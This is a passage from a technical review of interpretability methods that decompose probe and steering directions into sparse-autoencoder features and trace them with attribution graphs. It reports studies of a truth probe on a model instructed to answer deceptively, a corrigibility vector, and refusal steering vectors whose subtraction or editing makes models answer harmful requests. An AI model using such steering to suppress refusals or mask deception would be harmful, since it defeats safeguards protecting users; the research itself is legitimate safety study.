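These readings depend on the feature labels, and the labels in Palit and colleagues' main text do not always match those in their appendix. According to the appendix, the first-layer feature for swear words and slurs is the same one that was active in 87 of 100 film reviews, where they label it as the register of film criticism. A layer 9 feature that they call a truth detector for news-style claims about institutions is elsewhere labeled as a feature for city names. Another supposed marker of truth, in layer 1, is described as responding to academic institutions in one place and to French names and text in another. The comparison feature from layer 11 has a counterpart in the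 appendix with the same example phrases, but at layer 0. These disagreements are more serious than typographical errors because a person auditing a probe would take the labels as the main result. If the "truth" features really detect city names, they may reflect a dataset full of cities more than they reflect truth.

The graphs reuse some features. Those that best predicted the score appeared in 6 to 21 times as many graphs as a random feature did. A random feature is easy to outperform, because most features in a large dictionary are inactive on any given prompt. Reasoning and truthfulness shared few features, though one might expect them to be related. Their average overlap was below 7% of their combined features at every pair of layers.

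### Predicting a probe's accuracy from the shape of its graph

Palit and colleagues also asked whether they could predict a probe's accuracy without looking at the features. They described each graph with 35 numbers, such as how many nodes it had, how densely they were connected and how concentrated the influence was in a few nodes. They averaged these numbers over 100 prompts for each combination of concept and layer, then trained a model of many small decision trees to predict the probe's accuracy from these averages.

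On held-out combinations in Gemma-2-2B, the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.91. A linear model reached 0.65, and a baseline that used only the layer reached 0.08. None of 200 shuffles of the accuracies came close to the real result. In the graphs of more accurate toxicity probes, a few strong nodes accounted for more of the influence.

The correlation is impressive, but there were only about 100 combinations, and the held-out ones were not very independent of the rest. If the toxicity probe at layer 12 was in the test set, the ones at layers 11 and 13 were probably in the training set. Neighbouring layers have similar accuracy, and Palit and colleagues measured that their graphs share about 90% of their features from the middle layers upwards, so the model could do well by matching a held-out graph to its neighbours in the training set.

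Leaving out a whole concept is a harder test. In Gemma-2-2B, the method passed it for sentiment and reasoning, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.95. This is the best evidence that the shape of a graph carries some general information. In Llama-3.2-1B, the same test gave correlations between −0.74 and 0.48, and the pattern reversed for reasoning, with denser graphs at the less accurate layers. The shape of a graph is therefore not yet a reliable way to judge a probe in a new model.

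### When the output depends on the concept

How much a concept score can change without changing the output probably depends on what the model is doing. After a toxic sentence or a film review, the next word often has little to do with toxicity or sentiment, so it is not very surprising that the score can be lowered without changing that word. Reward models, by contrast, grade other models' answers with a single number. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying them, treats that number as the dot product of an activation with one fixed vector, so the traced score is the model's output.

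A truth probe on a model that has to answer "True" or "False" falls in between. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied this case in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, instructed to answer deceptively. They used SAE features at a single layer and built no attribution graph, but they included the random control that Palit and colleagues left out.

One experiment ranked the features in two ways: by the dot product of the decoder vector with the probe direction, and by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to the feature. The top 100 features on each list had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one. Removing 16 features near the top of both lists changed 12.1% of the model's answers. Removing the 16 best aligned with the probe changed 6.8%, and removing 16 random features changed 0.7%. Removing the whole probe direction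 from the activation changed 18.1%.

Both studies found that a feature can contribute a lot to a probe's score while having little effect on the model's behaviour. But Tiwari and colleagues also selected 16 features by their contribution to the score, which takes into account how strongly each was active. Removing these features shifted the score by 40% and changed 17.6% of answers, nearly as many as removing the whole direction. Edges in an attribution graph also multiply alignment by activation strength, so this set is the closest to what a probe-seeded graph would pick out. For this task, therefore, the features that produced the concept score also produced much of the direction's effect on the answer. This fits the messier truthfulness results in Gemma-2-2B better than the clean toxicity results.

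The random control is weaker than it looks because most of the SAE's 16,384 features are inactive at any one token, and removing an inactive feature does nothing. Random *active* features would be a fairer comparison. In a run on 800 statements, removing the features near the top of both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The removal made the model less likely to say "True" whether or not the statement was true, rather than making it more honest.

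## The case for rewriting the direction in dictionary features first

Researchers who trace the direction itself have to trace many prompts and look for recurring features, as Palit and colleagues did, before they can tell what a probe relies on. Researchers who rewrite the direction first hope to learn this before tracing anything. They approximate the direction as a weighted sum of a few dictionary vectors, read the labels of the matching features, and then trace those features instead of the direction.

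Rewritten in dictionary features, the direction might be "0.7 × insults + 0.4 × swear words − 0.3 × formal writing". A person can read this list, unlike the 2,304 numbers that make up a direction in Gemma-2-2B. If the list for a truth probe included a feature for city names, a researcher would know to distrust the probe before using it. The list is also the same for every prompt, and comparing two lists shows what two directions have in common. Each feature can have its own graph, which should be easier to read than one graph that mixes the causes of insults with those of formal writing.

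In Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024), Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda report finding a confound by rewriting a steering vector in dictionary features. The vector, for weddings in GPT-2 XL, was the difference between the activations on "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". The sentences differ in length, so the method pads the shorter one with spaces. When they decomposed the vector with an SAE, a feature for spaces was as strong as the strongest wedding feature. The vector steered better after they removed two such irrelevant features.

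The price of a short list is the remainder, the part of the direction that the chosen vectors don't reproduce, which can be large.

### Choosing a few dictionary vectors

Let w be the concept direction, scaled to length one, and let d₁, d₂ and so on be the decoder vectors, also of length one. The aim is to find coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on that minimise

‖w − (a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …)‖²

with at most k of them nonzero. The vector inside the bars is the remainder, and the coverage is 1 minus its squared length.

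Trying every combination is hopeless. There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 10 features from a dictionary of 16,384. In the same Google DeepMind update, Lewis Smith describes algorithms that choose one vector at a time instead. The simplest is matching pursuit:

1. Start with the whole direction as the remainder.
2. Take the dot product of every dictionary vector with the remainder, and pick the vector whose dot product is largest in absolute value.
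3. Add that dot product to the vector's coefficient, and subtract the dot product times the vector from the remainder.
4. Repeat from step 2 until there are k vectors.

(Smith's pseudocode uses the absolute value as the coefficient too, which loses the sign. Anyone copying it for a concept direction has to correct this.)

When matching pursuit picks a new vector, it leaves the earlier coefficients unchanged, even though dictionary vectors overlap and the new one can change the best coefficients for the others. Orthogonal matching pursuit instead refits all the chosen coefficients with least squares after every pick. The refit is slow on graphics processors, so Smith recommends gradient pursuit, which replaces it with a single update. The dot products from step 2 give the gradient, which is the direction to move the chosen coefficients to reduce the error. Gradient pursuit moves them all in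 that direction at once, by the distance that reduces the error most. Smith's version then sets any negative coefficients to zero, because feature strengths in an SAE are never negative.

The SAE's encoder computes coefficients in one pass. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes this as an approximation to a proper search, with the largest errors when features are correlated. The encoder is an even worse choice for directions, because it was trained on activations and a direction is unlike those inputs.

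### Why the coefficients need signs

A made-up model has a two-dimensional residual stream and two dictionary features. The "insult" feature has the decoder vector (1, 0) and the "anger" feature has (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 0.6. The toxicity direction is (0.8, −0.6).

The direction's dot product with the insult vector is 0.8, and with the anger vector it is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Matching pursuit therefore picks the insult vector first, with a coefficient of 0.8, which leaves a remainder of (0, −0.6). The anger vector's dot product with this remainder is −0.48, so the algorithm picks it next. A researcher who only ranked the dictionary vectors by their similarity to the direction would have missed the anger vector.

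Orthogonal matching pursuit now refits both coefficients and reproduces the direction exactly:

1.25 × (1, 0) − 0.75 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

After two picks, plain matching pursuit has coefficients of 0.8 and −0.48, which give 87% coverage. It would need more steps to approach 1.25 and −0.75. Gradient pursuit gives the same numbers here if it allows negative coefficients. If it doesn't, it stops at 0.8 on the insult vector, because adding any amount of the anger vector would increase the error. The remainder stays at (0, −0.6), which leaves 36% of the squared length uncovered.

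Most concept directions contrast two sets of texts, so they probably need negative coefficients as well as positive ones. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) builds steering directions from signed combinations of vectors in a small dictionary of 192. It cautions that a useful combination doesn't show that any one feature represents a single meaningful concept when active alone.

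### Optimising all the coefficients at once

Algorithms that pick one vector at a time cannot drop an early choice that later proves unnecessary. Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, avoided this by adjusting every coefficient together. They studied steering vectors meant to turn one class of image into another in LLaVA-NeXT, a model that takes images as well as text. One such vector made the model describe a photograph of hay bales as a picnic with pizza.

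Their method gives each of the roughly 32,000 dictionary vectors a coefficient and a switch. During optimisation, the switches can take values between off and on, with some random noise, so that gradient descent can adjust them. The loss is

1 − cosine similarity to the steering vector + λ × expected share of switches that are on

A larger λ gives a shorter list. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the result may need rescaling. With only 20 features, the approximations steered about as well as the full vectors. Features with positive coefficients were active on images of the target class, and those with negative coefficients on images of the original class, as one would hope for a difference between two classes.

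Another method starts from the encoder's coefficients and refines them. *Extracting SAE task features for ICL*, a 2024 post, applied it to task vectors, a kind of steering vector. If a prompt reads "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", the model learns from the examples to give antonyms. Averaging the activations at the arrows over many such prompts gives a task vector, and adding it to the activations on a prompt without examples makes the model give antonyms. Gradient pursuit worked badly on these vectors in the language model Phi-3 Mini. In some cases, the first 30 or so features it picked were active on most text.

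The researchers instead passed the task vector through the SAE encoder to get starting coefficients. They rebuilt a vector from these coefficients, added it to prompts without examples and measured the model's loss on the correct answers. They then kept adjusting the coefficients to reduce this loss plus a penalty on the coefficients' total size, until the number of active features stopped changing. That number fell from about 100 to between 8 and 15, and many of the remaining features were clearly related to the task. Starting from random coefficients did not work.

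The lists also showed that several tasks share features. The vectors for translating from English into different languages had a common feature for switching to a foreign language. They also had features that were active on foreign text and probably encode the target language.

However, this method looks for any short list of features that makes the model do the task, whether or not the list reproduces the original vector. The result can do the task better than the original. On one test of translating whole sentences into Spanish, the refined vector cut the loss from 18.1 to 14.7. The post rates the method's faithfulness to the original vector as low. The method is therefore good for finding features that cause a behaviour but poor for learning what a given direction contains. A probe has no steering loss to optimise, so a researcher would have to substitute something like classification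 accuracy, and the same problem would arise.

### Subtracting the codes of two sets of prompts

A difference of means doesn't need a search at all. Each activation is a sum of features, a constant and an error:

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c + ε

Averaging this over the texts with the concept, doing the same for the texts without it, and subtracting gives

θ = Δ₁d₁ + Δ₂d₂ + … + Δε

where Δ₁ is the difference in the average strength of feature 1 between the two sets, and Δε is the difference in the average error. The constant cancels. The coefficients can be negative, even though feature strengths can't, and the encoder only ever processes real activations. But the list is long, because thousands of features may differ slightly between the sets. Keeping only the largest differences shortens it and moves the rest into the remainder. The method also doesn't apply to the weight vector of a logistic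 regression, which is not a difference between averages.

Conmy and Nanda rebuilt the wedding vector from dictionary features, using one positive and one negative prompt. The rebuilt vector steered worse than the original at medium strengths and slightly better at high and low ones. They also tried keeping only the features of the positive prompt that they could interpret, such as those for "weddings" and "constantly", and this vector was much worse. Adding a few of the strongest features from the negative prompt to a similar short list improved the vector drastically, but they could not explain why. The plausible list of features had left out something important, which could not be seen from the labels.

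The results for an anger vector were more encouraging. The original vector was the difference between the activations on "Anger" and "Calm". On the last token of "Anger", the strongest feature was plainly about anger, though it made up only 16% of the total feature strength. Steering with that feature alone produced more angry text than steering with the original vector, while doing the same damage to the model's general predictions.

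### Cleaning steering vectors

Several groups use dictionary features to improve steering vectors without trying to explain them. Their results provide indirect evidence of how much irrelevant material concept directions contain. In *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) computed vectors for five behaviours in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including sycophancy, using 50 pairs of examples for each. They collected the features that were stronger on the positive examples and used GPT-4o-mini to classify each feature as relevant or irrelevant based on its label. On average, GPT-4o-mini classified about 8 as relevant and 104 as irrelevant.

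They then subtracted the irrelevant features from the vector and added about 10 relevant ones that the examples had not activated. The share of answers showing the target behaviour rose from 45.6% to 56.4%. Subtracting features alone raised it to 49.2% and adding them alone raised it to 52.8%, so much of the gain came from features that were not in the original direction.

The count of 104 irrelevant features probably overstates the problem, since it treats tiny and large differences between the two sets alike. Wang and colleagues also weighted each subtracted feature by its average strength on the positive examples, not by the difference between the sets. A feature that averages 5 on the positive examples and 4.9 on the other set is almost absent from the original vector, but they would subtract it in proportion to the 5. The cleaned vector may therefore push against such features rather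 than just leave them out.

In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) cleaned the activations before computing a direction from them. They kept the k features whose average strength differed most between the two sets and rebuilt every activation from these features plus the SAE's original error. They then trained a probe or took the difference of means as usual. They tested six behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B with 50 prompts each and measured how much steering increased the share of answers with the behaviour.

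For the difference of means, the average increase was 19.7 percentage points without cleaning and between 19.0 and 23.3 with it, depending on k. For linear probes, cleaning lowered the average increase at every k, from 17.3 points to between 12.3 and 16.3. Zhao and colleagues report an improvement for probes on four of the six behaviours, but only by taking the best of four values of k for each behaviour. The values of k ranged from 1,000 to 10,000, which is too many features for anyone to read as an explanation.

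### From a list of features to a graph

With a short list in hand, each feature on it becomes a target, weighted by its coefficient. The combined target is

T = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + …

An attribution graph traces a feature through its encoder vector, so the edge from an earlier feature s to the combined target is

A(s→T) = zₛ × (dₛ · J(a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + …))

This is the same formula as for tracing the direction itself, except that a weighted sum of encoder vectors replaces w. The sum includes only the features that are active on the prompt, so there may be only two or three features to trace from a list of ten.

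The search wrote the direction w as a sum of *decoder* vectors, but the graph replaces w with a sum of *encoder* vectors that uses the same coefficients. The search does not ensure that the two sums are equal.

The example with insults and anger shows that the combined target can differ from the toxicity score even when the encoder works perfectly. If each encoder vector responds only to its own feature, the encoder vectors must be (1, −0.75) for insults and (0, 1.25) for anger. A passage that is angry but not insulting might have an insult strength of 0 and an anger strength of 4. Its activation is then 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2), and its toxicity score is 0.8 × 2.4 − 0.6 × 3.2 = 0. But the combined target is 1.25 × 0 − 0.75 × 4 = −3. The graph would show anger lowering the toxicity score by 3, when the score is 0 and the anger feature has no effect on it.

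### Probes read and steering vectors write

The list was not wrong. It answered a question about writing, and a probe reads. Adding the toxicity direction to an activation with insult strength z₁ and anger strength z₂ gives

(z₁ + 1.25) × (1, 0) + (z₂ − 0.75) × (0.6, 0.8)

Used as a steering vector, the direction adds 1.25 units of insult and removes 0.75 units of anger. The decoder coefficients describe exactly how it changes the residual stream.

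For a probe, the useful quantity is how much the score changes when a feature becomes stronger. Taking the dot product of w with the sum for x gives

w · x = z₁(w · d₁) + z₂(w · d₂) + … + w · c + w · ε

The weight on feature i should therefore be w · dᵢ, which is 0.8 for insults and 0 for anger. In encoder vectors, the direction is 0.8 × (1, −0.75), a scaled copy of the insult encoder, so a single feature describes it completely.

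A good probe resembles an encoder vector because both have to detect one feature while ignoring others that overlap with it. This explains the tilt that Marks and Tegmark described in logistic regression. When the probe is expressed in decoder vectors, the tilt appears as negative coefficients on features that the probe has only learned to ignore. A difference of means is easier to describe in decoder vectors because it comes from what the model wrote into its activations. If a researcher uses it as a probe, though, its score still depends on w · dᵢ.

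A researcher who wants to explain a probe with SAE features can skip the sparse approximation. Multiplying w · dᵢ by the feature's strength on a given prompt gives its contribution to the probe's score on that prompt, and the researcher can then trace the features with the largest contributions. Tiwari and colleagues ranked features this way in one of their experiments. However, the list then varies from prompt to prompt, which loses part of the advantage of rewriting the direction first.

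Another fix is to keep the decoder coefficients and trace the dot product of the activation with each decoder vector instead of the feature's strength. These graphs add up to the graph of the direction, apart from the remainder. But the labels become unreliable. In the example, a passage with an insult strength of 5 and no anger still has a dot product of 3 with the anger decoder, because the two decoder vectors overlap.

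Unlike this one, real dictionaries have more features than dimensions, so no encoder can separate them all perfectly. Each feature's encoder and decoder vectors are also learned separately. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) proposes using one vector to both detect and reconstruct each feature. This vector sits between an encoding map and a decoding map that all features share. In such a dictionary, one fixed linear map would convert between the encoder and decoder vectors of every feature.

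### SAE or transcoder

A probe usually reads the residual stream, so the natural dictionary is an SAE trained on that stream at the same layer. The SAE's decoder vectors reconstruct everything in the stream, including the embedding and what attention heads have copied from other tokens. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) instead trains a small SAE on steering vectors.

A transcoder's decoder vectors reconstruct only the output of an MLP. For a probe at layer 14, the layer 14 transcoder covers only what that MLP adds, but much of the direction may reflect earlier layers or attention. Pooling the transcoders from all layers up to 14 helps by covering the earlier MLPs' outputs. (A CLT feature would enter the pool as the sum of its decoder vectors up to layer 14.) The pool still lacks vectors for embeddings and for MLP outputs that an attention head has changed while copying them. A search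 over so many vectors might reproduce the direction closely anyway, but partly with unrelated features.

Transcoders have the advantage that their features are already nodes in the graph, whereas SAE features are not, at least in circuit-tracer. The dictionaries listed in *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the PyPI page for a fork of the library, are all transcoders or CLTs. A researcher can still use a residual stream SAE to choose the features, then enter their encoder vectors as custom targets and trace backwards from there through transcoders.

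Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, came close to this. They trained residual stream SAEs, attention output SAEs and transcoders for all 18 layers of Gemma-1 2B, and refined task vectors into short lists of features as in the 2024 post. They then built graphs of how the model does each task, starting from its loss on the answers rather than from the task vector. The listed features still appeared in these graphs, and about 90% of their total activation was on the arrows, just before the model has to answer.

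The graphs also led back to a different set of features one layer earlier. These were active almost entirely on the answers in the prompt's examples and seem to detect which task the examples show. When Kharlapenko and colleagues removed these detectors, with attention patterns frozen, the matching features from the task vectors became much weaker for most tasks. The link between detector and matching feature was unusually weak for two tasks, one of which was naming a person's profession. The researchers searched only layers 10 to 17, so the graphs don't show how the detectors arise from the words of the prompt.

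## The case against using a dictionary trained on activations

Writing a concept direction as a combination of dictionary features assumes that the dictionary contains the direction's components. Critics see no reason to expect this, because a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary from activations, and a concept direction is not an activation, whether it is a difference of means or a probe's weight vector.

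Critics can also point out that an SAE is trained to reduce its squared error on whole activations. If a concept shifts an activation by a tenth of its length, missing the concept completely adds only about 1% of the activation's squared length to the error. A dictionary could therefore reconstruct activations well and still lack the vectors needed to represent a small difference between them.

The objection goes back to *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, in which Mayne, Yang and Mahdi investigated why earlier attempts had mixed results. Their main example was corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or change it. They used 290 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model consents to being less helpful to users who don't pay. For each question, they recorded the activations on the letters of the corrigible answer and the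 other answer, then averaged the differences across questions to get the steering vector. They used the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B at layer 14, where steering worked best, and an SAE with 16,384 features, of which about 173 are active on a typical token.

### Almost the same code as a vector of zeros

Mayne and colleagues passed the corrigibility vector through the SAE's encoder, and then did the same with a vector of zeros. A vector of zeros contains nothing, so it should activate nothing. These were the five strongest features for each:

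| Feature | Corrigibility vector | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | not in top five |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 15471 | not in top five | 11.84 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

The encoder's formula, σ(e · x + b), explains the similarity. For a zero vector, the dot product is zero and only the bias b remains. The corrigibility vector is much shorter than any normal activation, so its dot products are small compared with the largest biases. On feature 4888, the dot product contributes only about 6 of the activation of 95. Four of the vector's top five features, all except 12695, are also on the zero vector's list. Those four rank highly because of the SAE's biases, so their labels are not evidence about corrigibility. Features 4888 and 15603 also came top for the six other behaviours that Mayne and colleagues tested, including sycophancy,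 refusal and hallucination.

Making the vector longer doesn't fix the problem. Activations have components that are present whatever the text. On random text, an activation's dot product with feature 4888's encoder vector is strongly negative on average, and the SAE has learned a bias of about +86 that brings the total back to around zero. Subtracting one average activation from another removes the shared components, but the encoder still adds the bias. Multiplying the corrigibility vector by ten would raise its dot product from about 6 to 60 and the feature's strength to about 149, which is even more misleading.

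Leaving out the bias would only partly help. The dot product e · θ is the difference in a feature's average input between the two sets of prompts. That input can differ between the sets while staying too low to activate the feature on either, so the list would include features that were never active.

### Negative parts that disappear or change their name

An encoder also can't output the negative strengths needed to represent a difference between two sets of prompts. Of the features that were active on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were stronger on the negative prompts. The steering vector should lower these features, but the encoder can only leave them at zero or raise them. For each of the seven behaviours, between 44 and 58 of the 100 features that differed most were stronger on the negative prompts.

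These figures show how much of the difference an encoder cannot express. They don't show that every negative part matters to the behaviour, because we would expect a share of about half from subtracting any two similar sets.

A negative part can also reappear as a positive feature with a different label. Feature 14004 was strongly active on the negative corrigibility prompts and not on the positive ones, so the vector points away from it, and the encoder gave it a strength of 0.00. Feature 3517 was rarely active on either set. But its cosine similarity with 14004 is −0.82, so a vector pointing away from 14004 points largely towards 3517, and the encoder activated 3517.

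Such a mistake can look convincing. Suppose a direction were exactly −1 times the decoder vector of feature 14004, and the cosine between that decoder vector and the one for feature 3517 were −0.82. The direction's dot product with the decoder vector of 3517 would then be 0.82. A method that allows only positive coefficients could use 3517 alone and reach 67% coverage, even though 3517 had almost nothing to do with the prompts.

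### What the replies settle

People who favour rewriting the direction can answer most of these objections. Gradient pursuit, like the optimisation that Rajaram and colleagues used, works with the decoder vectors alone, so the encoder's bias has no effect. Signed coefficients allow a value of −1 on feature 14004. Subtracting the codes of two sets of prompts, which Mayne and colleagues themselves propose, uses the encoder only on real activations. Mayne and colleagues' experiments are strong evidence against passing a direction through an encoder, but much weaker evidence against using the dictionary's vectors in some other way.

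The objection hardly affects tracing the direction itself, which uses the dictionary only on what the model computed for a real prompt.

### Several decompositions that fit equally well

A harder problem is that a direction can have several good decompositions. Suppose that a dictionary has a feature for refusing a request, with the decoder vector d, and a feature for complying, with the decoder vector −d. A direction equal to d is then +1 × refusing, or −1 × complying, or half of each:

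d = 1 × d = −1 × (−d) = 0.5 × d − 0.5 × (−d)

All three have 100% coverage. Whether one calls the direction "more refusal" or "less compliance" still matters, because such labels are seldom exact opposites and each feature has its own graph of causes. A researcher who traced the compliance feature might be explaining why a model treated a question as harmless, when the probe was detecting something alarming in it.

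Signed coefficients solved the problem of missing negative parts, but they also make this ambiguity possible. Positive coefficients alone would allow only the first version. For a pair like 14004 and 3517, which are not exact opposites, one version will usually fit better, but the gap may be so small that the other would fit better on a different sample of prompts.

Opposed pairs arise partly from the way researchers build SAEs. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) explain in *AbsTopK* that an ordinary SAE needs two features to cover an axis such as male and female, because feature strengths can't be negative. Their SAE keeps the strengths that are largest in absolute value, with their signs, so one feature can be positive on "man" and negative on "woman". In four tests on two models, steering with this SAE scored within one point of steering with the difference of means on a safety benchmark. Ordinary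 SAEs scored only 0.4 to 3.1 points lower than the new SAE, so the practical gain was modest. To use such features as nodes in an attribution graph, someone would have to train transcoders in the same way.

Removing the opposed pairs doesn't make the decomposition unique. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct activations equally well and still activate different features. The theorem doesn't show that trained dictionaries have this property, so Nelson et al. also trained SAEs several times on activations from Pythia-160M, changing only the random seed, and matched their features. Each SAE had 40 active features per token, and two runs shared roughly 23 of them. When the SAEs used signed strengths, two runs shared about 31.

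Nelson and colleagues also used orthogonal matching pursuit instead of the encoder to choose the features. Two runs then agreed on about 21 features for the ordinary SAE, slightly fewer than with its encoder, and about 23 for the signed SAE, far fewer than with its encoder. Searching over decoder vectors avoids the encoder's bias, but on this evidence it doesn't make the choice of features more reliable. These tests used activations, which the dictionaries were trained to reconstruct, and the choice is presumably no more reliable for directions.

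Two opposite readings may also both be correct. Mayne and colleagues suggest that a steering vector's meaning may depend on the activation it is added to. If the compliance feature is active, adding d weakens it; if not, adding d may switch on the refusal feature instead. No single list would then describe the vector on every prompt. They did not test this, but if they are right, the list loses its main advantage over a graph.

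### Dictionaries trained on differences

If a dictionary handles directions poorly because they are unlike its training data, one remedy is to change that data. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) train an autoencoder on differences between the activations of paired texts. Their example pairs "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame". The shape and the object are the same in both, so they cancel, and the autoencoder only has to separate the three concepts that changed. Its codes can be positive or negative.

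Because of the cancellation, the method has a guarantee that ordinary SAEs lack. No linear map can separate more concepts than an activation has dimensions, but the number of concepts that vary within a set of pairs may be within that limit. Joshi and colleagues prove that, in that case, their method recovers one direction per varying concept, up to order and scale. They assume that the model represents concepts linearly, that the concepts' vectors are linearly independent and that no two concepts always change together.

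The method had a smaller advantage on real data than the theory might suggest. In Gemma-2-2B, the researchers measured how well the learned features correlated with labelled concepts, with 1 being a perfect match. On a constructed dataset with two correlated concepts, their method scored 0.90 and the standard Gemma SAE 0.58. On questions about truthfulness the scores were 0.76 and 0.74, and on refusal 0.62 and 0.61. A probe with access to the labels beat both on all four real datasets. The main experiments used the final layer, but many concept directions come from middle layers.

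*Disentangling Steering Vectors*, by Hiramatsu and colleagues, applies the same idea to one steering vector at a time. In one experiment, they collected activations on unsafe and safe answers from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They paired each unsafe activation with the most similar safe one and trained an SAE with just 16 features on the differences. Strengths can't be negative in this SAE, but that matters less here because if unsafe answers have less of something, the SAE can learn a decoder vector that points towards having less of it.

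They named each feature by steering with it and having GPT-5.4 describe how the answers changed. Some features of the "unsafe" vector were about refusing, such as one that made the model say a request was illegal, which may explain why the vector was so poor at making models comply with harmful requests. In the middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, removing a refusal feature from the vector raised the score on a benchmark of harmful compliance from 0.057 to 0.352. The effect was smaller in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B (0.014 to 0.084) and slight in the later layers of both models. The dictionary had revealed something real about at least one vector, even though nobody had labelled refusals in the data.

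Hiramatsu and colleagues' dictionaries also reproduce the original difference of means well. After rescaling, the average cosine similarity was 0.96, which corresponds to about 92% coverage. Rescaling is harmless here because subtraction has already removed the shared components from the training data. But they fitted each dictionary to differences from the same data, so a close match is not surprising. The reconstruction also used 9 to 14 of the 16 features, and only 2 to 7 per dictionary passed their checks for relevance, accurate labels and overlap, so much of the reconstruction may depend on features without a usable label.

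They also acknowledge that the result is not unique. A second random seed produced most of the same themes, but the refusal feature did not reappear in the later layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, gave features with about equally consistent effects but different meanings. In that layer, the SAE's features concerned disruption, grooming, hacking and explosives, while the only usable direction from singular value decomposition made the model write the word "online".

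These dictionaries are poorly suited to tracing upstream causes because their features represent changes between two activations, and a single prompt has only one activation at each place. Passing that activation through an encoder trained on differences would repeat the original mistake in reverse. A researcher could use a feature's vector as a custom target and trace it back through transcoders, but then every named node upstream would come from a dictionary trained on activations. Avoiding such dictionaries altogether would require something like a transcoder for differences at every layer, which neither paper builds. The labels from Hiramatsu and colleagues also describe a feature's effect on the model's output, but someone tracing causes needs to know what makes the model write along that feature's vector.

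### Following a steering vector without a dictionary

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B without using a feature dictionary. Their basic steering vector was the difference of means between harmful and harmless requests. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model answer harmful ones.

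They ran each model on the same text with and without steering, and asked which connections carried the effect. The nodes were attention heads and whole MLPs. For a connection from component u to component v, they estimated the importance as

(u steered − u unsteered) · (average gradient at v)

The gradient measures how a change in v's input would affect the gap between the logits of two tokens, the one the steered model chooses and the one the unsteered model chooses. For each response token on which the two runs disagreed, the gradient was averaged over ten steering strengths, up to the full one.

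To test the ranking, the researchers kept the most important connections and set all others to their unsteered values. About 10% of the connections recovered 85% of the steering effect (900 of 8,790 in Gemma, and between 8% and 11% across the models). The remaining connections alone recovered almost none of it. The researchers seem to have chosen and tested the connections on the same prompts, which may inflate the result somewhat, but random sets twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

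In a separate test, the researchers froze every attention pattern at its unsteered values, so steering could change what the attention heads copied but not which positions they copied from. This made steering only 8.83% less effective on average, with losses between 3% and 15% depending on the model and task. Freezing what the heads copied made it 64% less effective. Attribution graphs also freeze attention patterns, so the small loss in the first case is encouraging for them. But the test covers only what happens after a refusal vector is added, not how a model comes to write along the refusal direction by itself.

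Because the patterns matter so little, Cheng and colleagues could read the vector through the heads' fixed weights. Apart from scaling, a head turns a steering vector s into Ms, where M is the product of the head's value and output weights. They looked for the tokens whose unembedding vectors were closest to Ms. For one vector in Gemma, the tokens closest to s itself were meaningless, such as "httphttps", but those closest to Ms for one head included "prohibition" and "forbidding". This method needs no training and doesn't depend on the prompt. However, they show a selection from the top 20 tokens for each head, and one head's tokens made sense only after they reversed its sign.

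They also trained two other kinds of refusal vector. The cosine similarities between the three kinds were only 0.10 to 0.42, yet their circuits overlapped by roughly 90% or more and worked almost interchangeably. A dictionary would probably give quite different lists for vectors so far apart, but those differences would be mostly irrelevant to explaining how steering causes refusal. In Llama, the difference-of-means vector kept most of its effect on a jailbreak benchmark when Cheng and colleagues set all but 9 of its 3,072 numbers to zero.

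Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue more generally that a model's behaviour can't identify a unique steering vector, because adding a component to the vector that has no effect on later layers leaves the behaviour unchanged. Their experiments are less persuasive than the argument. In one case, two vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 had nearly the same effect on sentiment, which could mean that neither had much effect.

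Cheng and colleagues' method can't trace upstream causes, because the steered and unsteered runs are identical below the layer where they add the vector, which leaves no difference to attribute. It therefore can't show which words of a harmful request lead the model to write along the refusal direction. The method also treats each MLP as a single unit. Cancelling the vector's direct effect on the MLPs made steering about 45% less effective, so much of the steering effect depends on computation inside the MLPs that the method doesn't examine.

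Carrying a concept direction backwards through the same weights, as Dunefsky and Cohan did, would show which heads and tokens contributed to the concept score. But splitting an MLP's contribution into parts that a person can name still requires something like a transcoder.

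## How much of a direction a sparse dictionary covers

A researcher can test how well a dictionary represents a concept direction by approximating the direction with k dictionary vectors and measuring what is left. Let w be the direction scaled to length one, ŵ its best approximation and r = w − ŵ the remainder. At the least-squares fit, r is perpendicular to ŵ, so

1 = ‖ŵ‖² + ‖r‖²

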